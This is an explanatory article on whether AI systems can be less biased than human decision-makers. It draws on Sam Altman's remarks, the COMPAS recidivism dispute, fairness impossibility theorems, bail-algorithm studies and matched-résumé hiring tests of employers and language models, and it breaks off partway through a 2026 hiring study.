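# Whether AI systems can be less biased than humans, and how political pressure bears on that goal

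## What the claim says, and what counts as bias

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a consistent tendency to favour or disfavour some people, groups or opinions without good reason. The subject includes software that estimates who will repay a loan, do a job well or commit another crime, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions about politics for a very large public. People made these judgements before software did, often badly, so a biased machine can still improve on the person it replaces. Coglianese and Lai (2022) apply that standard to public agencies in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, where they argue that digital algorithms should be judged by whether they work better than human decision-making, not by whether they are perfect.

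In March 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the podcast host Lex Fridman complained that many people can no longer state an opponent's view fairly because they have already dismissed the opponent as stupid or evil. Altman thought that OpenAI could make its GPT systems "way less biased than any human" because "there won't be that emotional load there", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. When Fridman said that there might be political pressure, Altman agreed that "there might be pressure to make a biased system" and narrowed his prediction, saying "the technology, I think will be capable of being much less biased". Asked whether he worried about pressure from society, politicians and money, he replied that he both worried about it and wanted it, since people at OpenAI live in a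 bubble and should not make all these decisions themselves. He wanted society to have "a huge degree of input", and admitted that such input is also pressure, in a way.

He also predicted that no single model will ever strike everyone as unbiased on every topic, according to New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword*, which groups his remarks from the interview by theme. He said OpenAI would make the default version as neutral as it could, but that this "is not that neutral" when the same version has to suit more than one person, so he put his hopes in giving users more control.

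Altman repeated the comparison on 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on capital rules for large banks. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago's business school asked what he would say to people who fear that AI used for credit scoring will pick up patterns nobody wants it to use. Altman said the question was "deeply outside" his expertise, then gave two answers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He said first that a lender can tell a language model in plain words to leave certain facts out of a decision, and the model will generally comply. He also said that because humans are "quite biased" and AIs are "dispassionate and unemotional", a "correctly built" AI could be "a significant debiasing force in many industries". He added that he had not expected this of earlier approaches to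 AI.

The two remarks address different problems, though they sound alike. The 2023 remark was about whether a machine can give a fair account of views that its makers reject. The 2025 remark was about whether a machine can score borrowers without repeating old discrimination. Lack of emotion is a decent reason to hope for a fair summary of an opponent's argument, but a much weaker reason to trust a credit score. A system without emotions can still learn from decades of records in which loan officers turned certain people away, and repeat the pattern.

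Altman's claim is also about what the technology can do, not what products will do. He said only that a correctly built system could reduce bias. MRC Free Speech America (2025), an arm of the conservative Media Research Center, missed this distinction when it answered him in August. It reported him as asserting that AI is unbiased, objected that humans program it, and listed chatbot answers that it found objectionable. In one of its tests, five of six chatbots would not directly affirm that Jerusalem is Israel's capital. Hand-picked answers from a campaign group are weak evidence, but even a careful survey of current chatbots would be evidence only about the products, which can have a slant that nothing in the underlying technology forced on them.

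Most people still care mainly about the products, and Altman seems to agree. He later told Tucker Carlson in an interview that he loses sleep over "very small decisions" about how a model behaves, since they probably affect hundreds of millions of people (Fortune, 2025).

### How a language model is made

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system that learns from text to produce text of its own. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection that the developer has assembled from news sites, forums, databases and the general web. The resulting model can write almost anything a person might, including hateful or obscene material. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers give it sample questions with good answers, then pay people called raters to judge which of two answers to the same question is better, and train the model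 further towards the sort of answer raters prefer. Altman told Fridman that the raters' bias made him more nervous than any other bias in the system. Last, the developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The choice of text, the raters' taste and the instructions can each slant the answers, so someone who wanted to slant them deliberately could use any of the three. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes, whereas pre-training a large model again takes months and a great deal of money.

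### Kinds of bias, and noise

Suppose a bank uses software to approve loans. If the software marks an applicant down because she is a woman, that is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as sex or race. If the software has no information about sex but rewards long unbroken employment, and more women than men take years off to raise children, women as a group will do worse. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The bank can also make unequal errors. It might approve men and women at the same rate but, among applicants who would have repaid, reject far more women than men.

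Altman suggested to the bankers that they tell a model not to consider certain facts. At best, this addresses disparate treatment. The model can still use employment gaps unless someone forbids those too, and even then another fact in the file may correlate with sex almost as closely.

In 2023, Altman and Fridman mostly had political slant in mind, meaning a consistent tendency to favour one political side in content, tone or willingness to help. Slant is harder to identify than errors in lending, where the borrower eventually repays or defaults, because no later event settles who was right about an issue like abortion.

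Some of what people resent in human judges is inconsistency, which is a different fault from bias. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call it "noise" when judgements that ought to agree differ, such as when two judges in one courthouse give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary in the authors' own words, separates level noise, where one judge is harsher than another on average, from occasion noise, where the same judge varies with tiredness, mood or hurry.

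Professionals' judgments of the same case can differ widely. Econlib's review of the book describes a 1977 survey in which William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges the same cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from thirty days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. UChicago News describes a 1981 study in which 200 judges considered 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three. Such differences also occur outside courts. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, cites an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, but the actual difference was about 55 percent.

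Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, explained to Nesterak how bias and noise add up:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the judgements and the right answer. In the narrow statistical sense used here, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. A group of judges gives 27 months on average, which is three months too harsh, with a standard deviation of four months. Their mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A formula that always returns 28 months has a bias of four months and no noise, so its mean squared error is 4² = 16. The formula is more accurate than the judges even though it is more biased, so showing that a machine is more accurate than people does not show that it is less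 biased.

Altman's argument from emotion gives a good reason to expect less occasion noise from software, which does not get tired or lose its temper. In *Governing by Algorithm*, Sunstein (2022) makes roughly this case for government agencies. He argues that algorithms eliminate noise, and to that extent prevent unequal treatment, and that they can also counteract the mental shortcuts that lead people astray. He adds that an algorithm can still perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has shaped its inputs or the outcome it tries to predict. His point about noise holds for a fixed formula, which gives the same file the same score every time, but it applies less well to language models. Developers usually have them choose words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers, and a small change of wording can shift the answer further.

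Consistency also has a drawback that the equation leaves out. A harsh formula harms defendants in every court that adopts it, not just those who come before one harsh judge. Kahneman also counts only *unwanted* variability as noise. He told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to think alike, and the same surely goes for political opinion. If hundreds of millions of people question one model with a mild political lean, its answers may be very consistent and still be worse than the ordinary disagreement they displace.

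### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known quarrel over what counts as a biased machine began in May 2016 and had nothing to do with chatbots. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, reporters at the non-profit newsroom argued that the scores were biased against black defendants. The method is set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone whom the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, had put through COMPAS in 2013 and 2014, kept those from before trial, matched them to court records, and checked who picked up a new charge within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. For the black and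 white defendants with two full years of records, ProPublica's counts come out like this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (the base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher-risk score among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low-risk score among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
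| New arrest among those with a higher-risk score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than black ones to have a low score. Some critics said that 5 was too low a threshold for "higher risk", but when the reporters raised it to 8, the gap in false alarms grew, and black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated higher risk.

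Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge, and the company bases its defence on the bottom row. A judge can read a higher-risk score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race, because about six in ten people with such a score are arrested again in either group. Northpointe said the gap in errors was to be expected from unbiased scoring of groups with different distributions of scores.

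Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same people by different totals. The 805 black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated as higher risk make up 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest, but 37% of the black defendants with a higher-risk score. For the 349 white defendants wrongly rated as higher risk, the corresponding shares are 23% and 41%. So the tool looks much harder on black defendants by the first measure and slightly harder on white defendants by the second. The two measures are easy to confuse, and in its reply to the company ProPublica mistakenly described the 45% as a share of "higher risk defendants". ProPublica also quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman in the reply. He attributed the disagreement to point of view, because the scores might be unbiased to the person passing sentence but biased to the person receiving it.

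ProPublica also found a pattern that got much less attention. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the same score overstated the risk from women. Northpointe's own test was that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. The tool as Broward County used it failed that test on sex, though it roughly passed on race. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. Fixing the misleading score here would require disparate treatment, since a separate version for women scores people differently because of their sex.

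### Why the measures conflict

Northpointe's defence raises an obvious question: could a better tool satisfy both sides? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that it generally could not. Four quantities describe a tool's performance on any group, and one equation ties them together:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
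- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people flagged by the tool who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, so 1 − *FNR* is the share it catches.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and assumes nothing about how the tool works. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − *FNR*) × *pN* of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* people wrongly, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates and a flag is equally reliable in both, their false positive and false negative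 rates cannot both match.

Suppose the tool is used on two groups of 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in group A and 20 in group B. It catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, which is 40 people in A and 16 in B. In each group, 80% of the people it flags reoffend, so it must flag 50 people in A and 20 in B. That makes 10 false alarms among the 50 people in A who do not reoffend and 4 among the 80 in B, for false positive rates of 20% and 5%. A flag implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both, yet someone who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

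The false positive rates can be made equal, but each way of doing so makes something else worse. To bring group A's rate down to 5% while keeping its flags 80% reliable, the tool could catch only 10 of A's 50 reoffenders. Alternatively, the designers could let group B's rate rise to 20%. The tool would then flag 16 people in B wrongly and 16 rightly, so a flag would be right 80% of the time in A but only half the time in B. Chouldechova applied the first approach to the Broward data and found that, to match the white false positive rate with equally reliable scores, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of the 28% it actually missed. She thought it better, at least in some cases, to let reliability differ between groups. One way to do that is to set a different cut-off for each race, which is again disparate treatment, here used to correct unequal errors.

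Whether the errors matter depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which everyone with a high-risk score gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a gap of twelve months and the Broward rates, black defendants with no new arrest would have served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants with none. If a high score led to a place on a job scheme instead, people wrongly scored as high-risk would get extra help.

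Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a more general result at about the same time. They considered three conditions for scores that state a probability. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group should turn out to reoffend. The average score of those who do not reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

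The whole COMPAS argument relies on records of who was arrested again, which Chouldechova acknowledges is an imperfect measure of who committed another crime. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group's base rate is inflated, and every calculation that uses it inherits the police's bias. An algorithm that looks well calibrated on such data may only be good at predicting whom the police will arrest.

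Kleinberg and colleagues stress that their theorem holds however the scores are produced, and that it is "equally true" of a system of human decision-makers, so none of this counts for or against machines. A judge who detains defendants from two groups with different base rates faces the same conflict as COMPAS, even if she doesn't realize it. Few people noticed the conflict in judges because judges don't write down a score for each defendant that a reporter could check.

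The theorem is a weaker objection to Altman than it first appears, because it rules out only a decision-maker, human or machine, with no bias by any measure. Altman said "less biased", and one decision-maker can still do better than another by every measure at once. If the tool in the example had better information, so that it caught 95% of reoffenders and 95% of its flags were right, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 5% for group A and from 5% to 1.25% for group B. Group A's rate would still be four times group B's, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to under 4, and fewer people in either group would be wrongly flagged. A judge who was less accurate than that and harsher on group A could do worse than the tool by every measure. Another judge might miss more reoffenders but raise fewer false alarms, and the comparison would then depend on which mistake people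 mind more. Chouldechova considers fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, which implies that people can't use the formula to decide which mistake is worse.

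## Bail decisions: comparing an algorithm with judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial. The judge can accept a promise to return, demand money as a condition of release (cash bail), or order detention. The decision depends heavily on the judge's forecast of whether the defendant will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. Judges make millions of these forecasts a year and courts record what happens next, so bail is one of the best settings for comparing algorithms with human judges.

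### The missing outcomes

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court or been arrested again if released. The recorded outcomes, or "labels," from which an algorithm learns therefore cover only the defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes past bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

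Researchers can estimate how a detained man would have behaved by looking at released men of the same age with the same charge and record, but this can mislead them because judges see things that the data leave out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, gives a gang tattoo and an expression of remorse as examples. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper, and a judge releases the 60 who seem steady and detains the 40 who seem dangerous. If she can tell them apart better than chance, the 60 will behave better than the 40 would have. A researcher who assumes that the 40 would have behaved like the 60 will wrongly conclude that she jailed safe people and that an algorithm would have done better.

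Two of the authors of the theorem on conflicting fairness measures, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, worked with three others on a way round this. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, began with more than 750,000 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on the facts in the file, using a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Then they exploited the fact that cases reach judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of defendants. With invented numbers, the comparison runs like this:

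1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and strict judges release 80.
2. Start with the 90 whom the lenient judges released. The court knows how each of them behaved.
3. Have the algorithm rank those 90 by predicted risk and "detain" the ten riskiest. It now holds 20 of the original 100, as many as the strict judges do.
4. Count the offences among the 80 who remain, and compare them with the offences among the 80 whom the strict judges released.

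If the 80 people released by the strict judges commit 14 offences and the 80 released by the algorithm commit 11, the algorithm has chosen its extra detainees better. This comparison doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. But it only tests additional detentions, so it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed.

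The paper's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the algorithm re-ranks all defendants, which does require guesses about those who were jailed. If the algorithm detained as many people as the judges did, crime would fall by up to 24.7%. If crime stayed the same, the detention rate could fall by up to 41.9%. A city could have one of these gains or some of each, but not both in full. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that "crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

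The gain is so large because the judges were poor at identifying the riskiest defendants. According to the same review, they released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk rather than starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and jail low-risk people facing a serious charge.

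Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting crime, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. The model had learned the judges' habits but not their variation from case to case. Much of that variation is noise of the kind that tiredness and mood produce, so the result is good evidence for part of Altman's argument. But a model that imitates judges would also copy their consistent errors, such as putting too much weight on the current charge.

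### Objections to the simulation

The figure for crime depends partly on arrest records, which are as imperfect a guide to offending here as in the COMPAS data. Failure to appear is a more reliable measure because the court directly observes who is absent, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that findings based on it deserve more confidence. But those findings support a narrower claim, since missing a court date is very different from committing a robbery. Kleinberg and colleagues respond that every category of crime, including violent crime, fell in their simulation, though these results also depend on arrest records.

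Another objection is that judges may have goals other than minimising missed court dates. A judge might release a father so that he can keep his job, even though she knows he is a risk, and it would be unfair to count that as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law restricts these judges largely to considering what a defendant might do if released, whereas a sentencing judge also has to consider retribution and deterrence. They also checked whether a preference for defendants with jobs or spouses could explain the results, and the algorithm's gains remained.

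Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions where those mistakes occur works better than leaving all decisions to the judges. Letting it make every decision may or may not work better, depending on how one values the different outcomes. This result is more modest than that of the 2018 simulation and probably safer to rely on.

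The guesses about jailed defendants remain the weakest point. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these defendants might be than their files suggest. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of estimating such missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify. This is a serious reservation about the 24.7% and 41.9% figures, but a much weaker one about the comparison with lenient judges, which uses only outcomes the court observed.

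### Racial disparities

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could deliver its gains while also reducing racial disparities. Judges were jailing many low-risk people and releasing many high-risk ones, so it was possible to jail a smaller share of black defendants and still have less crime. But someone has to impose that goal on the algorithm, for instance by fixing the release rate for each racial group and letting the algorithm choose whom to release within each group. Under that rule, two people with the same predicted risk can get different decisions because of race, which is disparate treatment used to make outcomes more equal.

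A gap in release rates does not by itself show that judges treat equally risky people differently, because the groups may differ in average risk. Researchers can't measure that risk directly, since they don't know whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, again used the near-random assignment of New York judges. When a judge releases almost everybody, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group. The economists followed the trend from strict judges to lenient ones and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which gave them estimated rates for all black defendants and all white defendants.

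Arnold and colleagues could then measure how differently judges treat black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to this difference in treatment and the remaining third to differences in risk. Their measure covers decisions based on race itself and decisions based on apparently neutral facts that work against one group. They call this disparate impact, but in the terms of the COMPAS dispute it is closest to unequal errors. They found signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means using race as a rough guide to risk.

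In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, the same three economists applied the method to a machine-learning algorithm that used New York data without race or ethnicity. It still recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations. A simpler statistical formula discriminated to a similar extent.

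The disparity remained even though the designers left race out of the training data, which bears directly on what Altman told the bankers in 2025, that a lender can instruct a model to leave certain facts out. The 77% and two-thirds figures are shares of different gaps, so comparing them doesn't show that the algorithm was more biased than the judges. Some of the disparity may also result from making the scores equally reliable, given the conflict that Chouldechova proved, and removing it would mean using race in the decision.

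### What judges do with a score

No American court lets an algorithm decide bail as it did in the simulation. Judges see a score or recommendation and then decide for themselves, so the benefit depends on whether they follow the advice, and for which defendants.

Kentucky has scored defendants for risk since 1976, and the version of its tool in use from March 2011 to July 2013 added up points for yes-or-no questions, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. After a 2011 reform required judges to consult the score, releases rose, but more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the results, told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. A brief from the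 American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or in Virginia, which used a tool at sentencing, although individual judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Statewide averages can hide larger effects in close cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright, an economist, suggests that this was because judges could cite the recommendation in their defense if a defendant committed a crime after release. If so, the algorithm can change decisions without giving judges new information about the defendant.

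That protection did not benefit everyone equally. Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was black, according to a 2019 study described by The Intercept. Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The judges may have known other relevant facts, so the pattern alone does not prove disparate treatment, but it does mean that people with identical recommendations can have different chances of going home. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar pattern in Virginia, where judges who departed from the sentencing tool's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences.

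In a study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges considered details missing from its data, such as aggravating circumstances and violence against an adult. The judges who did worse also used extra information, but it was often unhelpful. They tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual discretion is most valuable when important facts, including morally important ones, are not readily available to an algorithm. The study of 62 judges suggests that only some judges use such facts well.

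### Two randomised trials

A trial can test this more directly by giving judges the score in some cases and withholding it in others. Kosuke Imai of Harvard and his co-authors ran such trials with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool used in dozens of American jurisdictions. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score a defendant's risk of missing court, of committing a new offence and of committing a new violent offence. A local formula then converts the scores into a recommendation.

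In Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. A coin-flip design removes part of the selective labels problem. Consider all the defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. The judge either releases them that way, which researchers can observe (true negatives, *TN*), or demands cash bail unnecessarily, which they cannot (false positives, *FP*). Because chance decided which cases came with a score, the total should be the same share of both groups. It therefore cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other:

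$$FP_{\text{with score}} - FP_{\text{judge alone}} = TN_{\text{judge alone}} - TN_{\text{with score}}$$

If judges correctly released 60 of every 100 defendants when they had the score and 57 when they did not, the score would have prevented three unnecessary demands for bail per 100 cases. Researchers could calculate this without knowing how many unnecessary demands remained.

The score made no significant difference to the judge's errors of either kind, overall or within groups defined by race or sex. The advice still had some influence, since the judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it.

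The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, but the researchers could put limits on how well it would have done. When the tool recommended cash bail but the judge released the person, the outcome was known. It was missing only when the tool recommended release and the judge demanded bail, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases in which the judge was not given a score. Within those limits, the tool alone would have demanded unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, most clearly for non-white defendants, without significantly reducing the number of missed offenders. The researchers varied the weight given to an unnecessary bail demand from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a wrongful release, and found no weighting at which the evidence favoured the tool over the judge.

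The second trial took place in four Utah counties, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases. Setting the two trials side by side shows how much depends on the judges. The percentages follow from the counts and shares that the two papers give:

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Tool recommended against release without cash bail | 36% | 35% |
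| Judges demanded cash bail, without the score | 25% | 82% |
| Judges demanded cash bail, with the score | 26% | 76% |

The tool was about equally strict in Wisconsin and Utah, but it was harsher than the Wisconsin judge and far more lenient than the Utah judges, who decided from paper files without a hearing. Whether an algorithm is harsher than people can therefore depend on which judges it is compared with. Seeing the score also influenced the Utah judges more than the Wisconsin judge. When the tool favoured release, the Utah judges agreed in about 20% of cases without seeing its advice and 28% with it.

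It is harder to say whether that shift was an improvement. In about half of all cases, the tool favoured release but the judge was stricter, so nobody saw how the defendant would have behaved if the judge had followed the tool. The researchers therefore had to assume that they could account for everything that influenced the judges' decisions. This assumption is more plausible here than usual, because they obtained all the papers the judges saw, including the arresting officers' sworn statements. Their answer depends on values, because the case for giving judges the score is stronger the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself.

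Imai and colleagues add an objection that applies to risk scores in general, including the one in the 2018 simulation. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Some defendants would offend with or without bail, and some would stay out of trouble in both cases. Cash bail keeps others from offending, and it may lead some to offend, for example if they lose a job while in jail. Two defendants can therefore have the same high score when bail would prevent an offence by only one of them.

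These trials do not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a more complex algorithm with full control over the decision. The PSA is closer to a points table, and judges could ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, put them between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. They conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most on real decisions. An analysis they cite of 22 studies found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias in their design. So there is fairly strong evidence that a good algorithm could beat bail judges, but only weak evidence that courts have obtained much of that benefit.

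### From risk scores to language models

Altman was talking about language models, but neither the New York simulation nor the PSA used one. Ben-Michael and colleagues did test one on the Wisconsin cases. They told Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant, and asked for a 0 (release) or a 1 (cash bail) with an explanation. They also turned off the randomness in its choice of words. The model chose unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the human judge in every group by race and sex, and it did not miss significantly fewer offenders.

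Llama 3 dates from 2024 and far more capable models now exist, so the result is poor evidence about what a current model would do. The design of the test matters more. The instructions were to demand bail if certain risks were "too high" and to release the defendant if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high", but they gave no figure for either, which left the model to set the acceptable level of risk. With the PSA, local officials set that level in a published formula, so anyone who disagrees with it can see what to change.

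A bail algorithm like the New York one also learns from what defendants did after release. A general-purpose language model learns mostly from what people have written, which includes a lot about crime and race but rarely what a particular defendant did later. Its answer may change with the wording of the request, so a good result with one prompt does not guarantee a good result with another. A court could still use the methods described here to test a particular model, with fixed instructions, on the court's own past cases. An employer testing a model on job applicants also faces a version of the selective labels problem, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

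## Hiring: testing people and language models with matched résumés

Economists who study hiring avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using fictitious applicants. In a matched-résumé test, they write equivalent applications, randomly assign each a name distinctive of Black or white Americans, and send both kinds to the same employers. If employers call back one group more often, the names must be the reason, because over thousands of applications nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

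### The human baseline

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. They then checked whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

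Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. Adjusted for other differences between the applications, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. Being over 40 lowered an applicant's chance of contact by another 0.6 points. Most earlier experiments had found larger proportional gaps by race, and Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others.

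Companies varied widely around that average. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong. Those 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the lost contacts. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

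Companies that handled callbacks centrally, from the same few phone numbers, had much smaller racial gaps. This fits the idea that consistent procedures leave less room for prejudice, which is also one reason to hope that software could be less biased than people. But centralised companies may differ from the rest in other ways.

### What the test misses

A matched-résumé test detects disparate treatment, since the employer is reacting to the name. It can't show the motive, because a recruiter who dislikes Black applicants and one who uses race as a rough guide to productivity produce the same gap. Names may also suggest social class, but Kline and colleagues found no clear sign that employers treated first names differently within the same race and sex, so the names probably mainly signal race and sex. The test also misses bias that appears only at the interview, or only towards applicants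 who are more or less qualified than the invented ones.

Matched-résumé tests miss disparate impact almost entirely, because a rule that penalises career breaks, for example, lowers both scores in a matched pair equally. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software, tested for disparate impact with real applicants in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They removed names and other personal details from roughly 10,000 pairs of applicant and job, then asked several language models to score each pair. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 77% of Asian applicants above the cut-off, compared with 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native Americans. These gaps could reflect real differences in experience, or the model could be undervaluing some kinds of experience. The selection rates alone can't show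 which.

Eightfold tested a product it sells and found it was close to parity and more accurate than any of the language models. The test counted candidates as successful if an employer had interviewed them, made them an offer or hired them, so accuracy here partly means agreement with past recruiters.

Matched résumés also can't show who would be good at the job. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment that followed applicants into the labour market, found that an AI assessment predicted their later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. This is good evidence of the AI's accuracy, but as the arithmetic of bias and noise showed, a more accurate judge can still be more biased.

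### Fourteen language models take the test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same kind of test to language models. They took 6,007 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. After dropping incomplete cases, the researchers had 24,024 pairs. They used a system prompt to instruct each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They presented one candidate at a time and turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words.

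The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes only for the White-coded name in 953 pairs and only for the Black-coded name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the gap within human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, citing the 2022 experiment. But the headline figure in that experiment is 2.1 points, and by that figure the model was about as biased as the companies.

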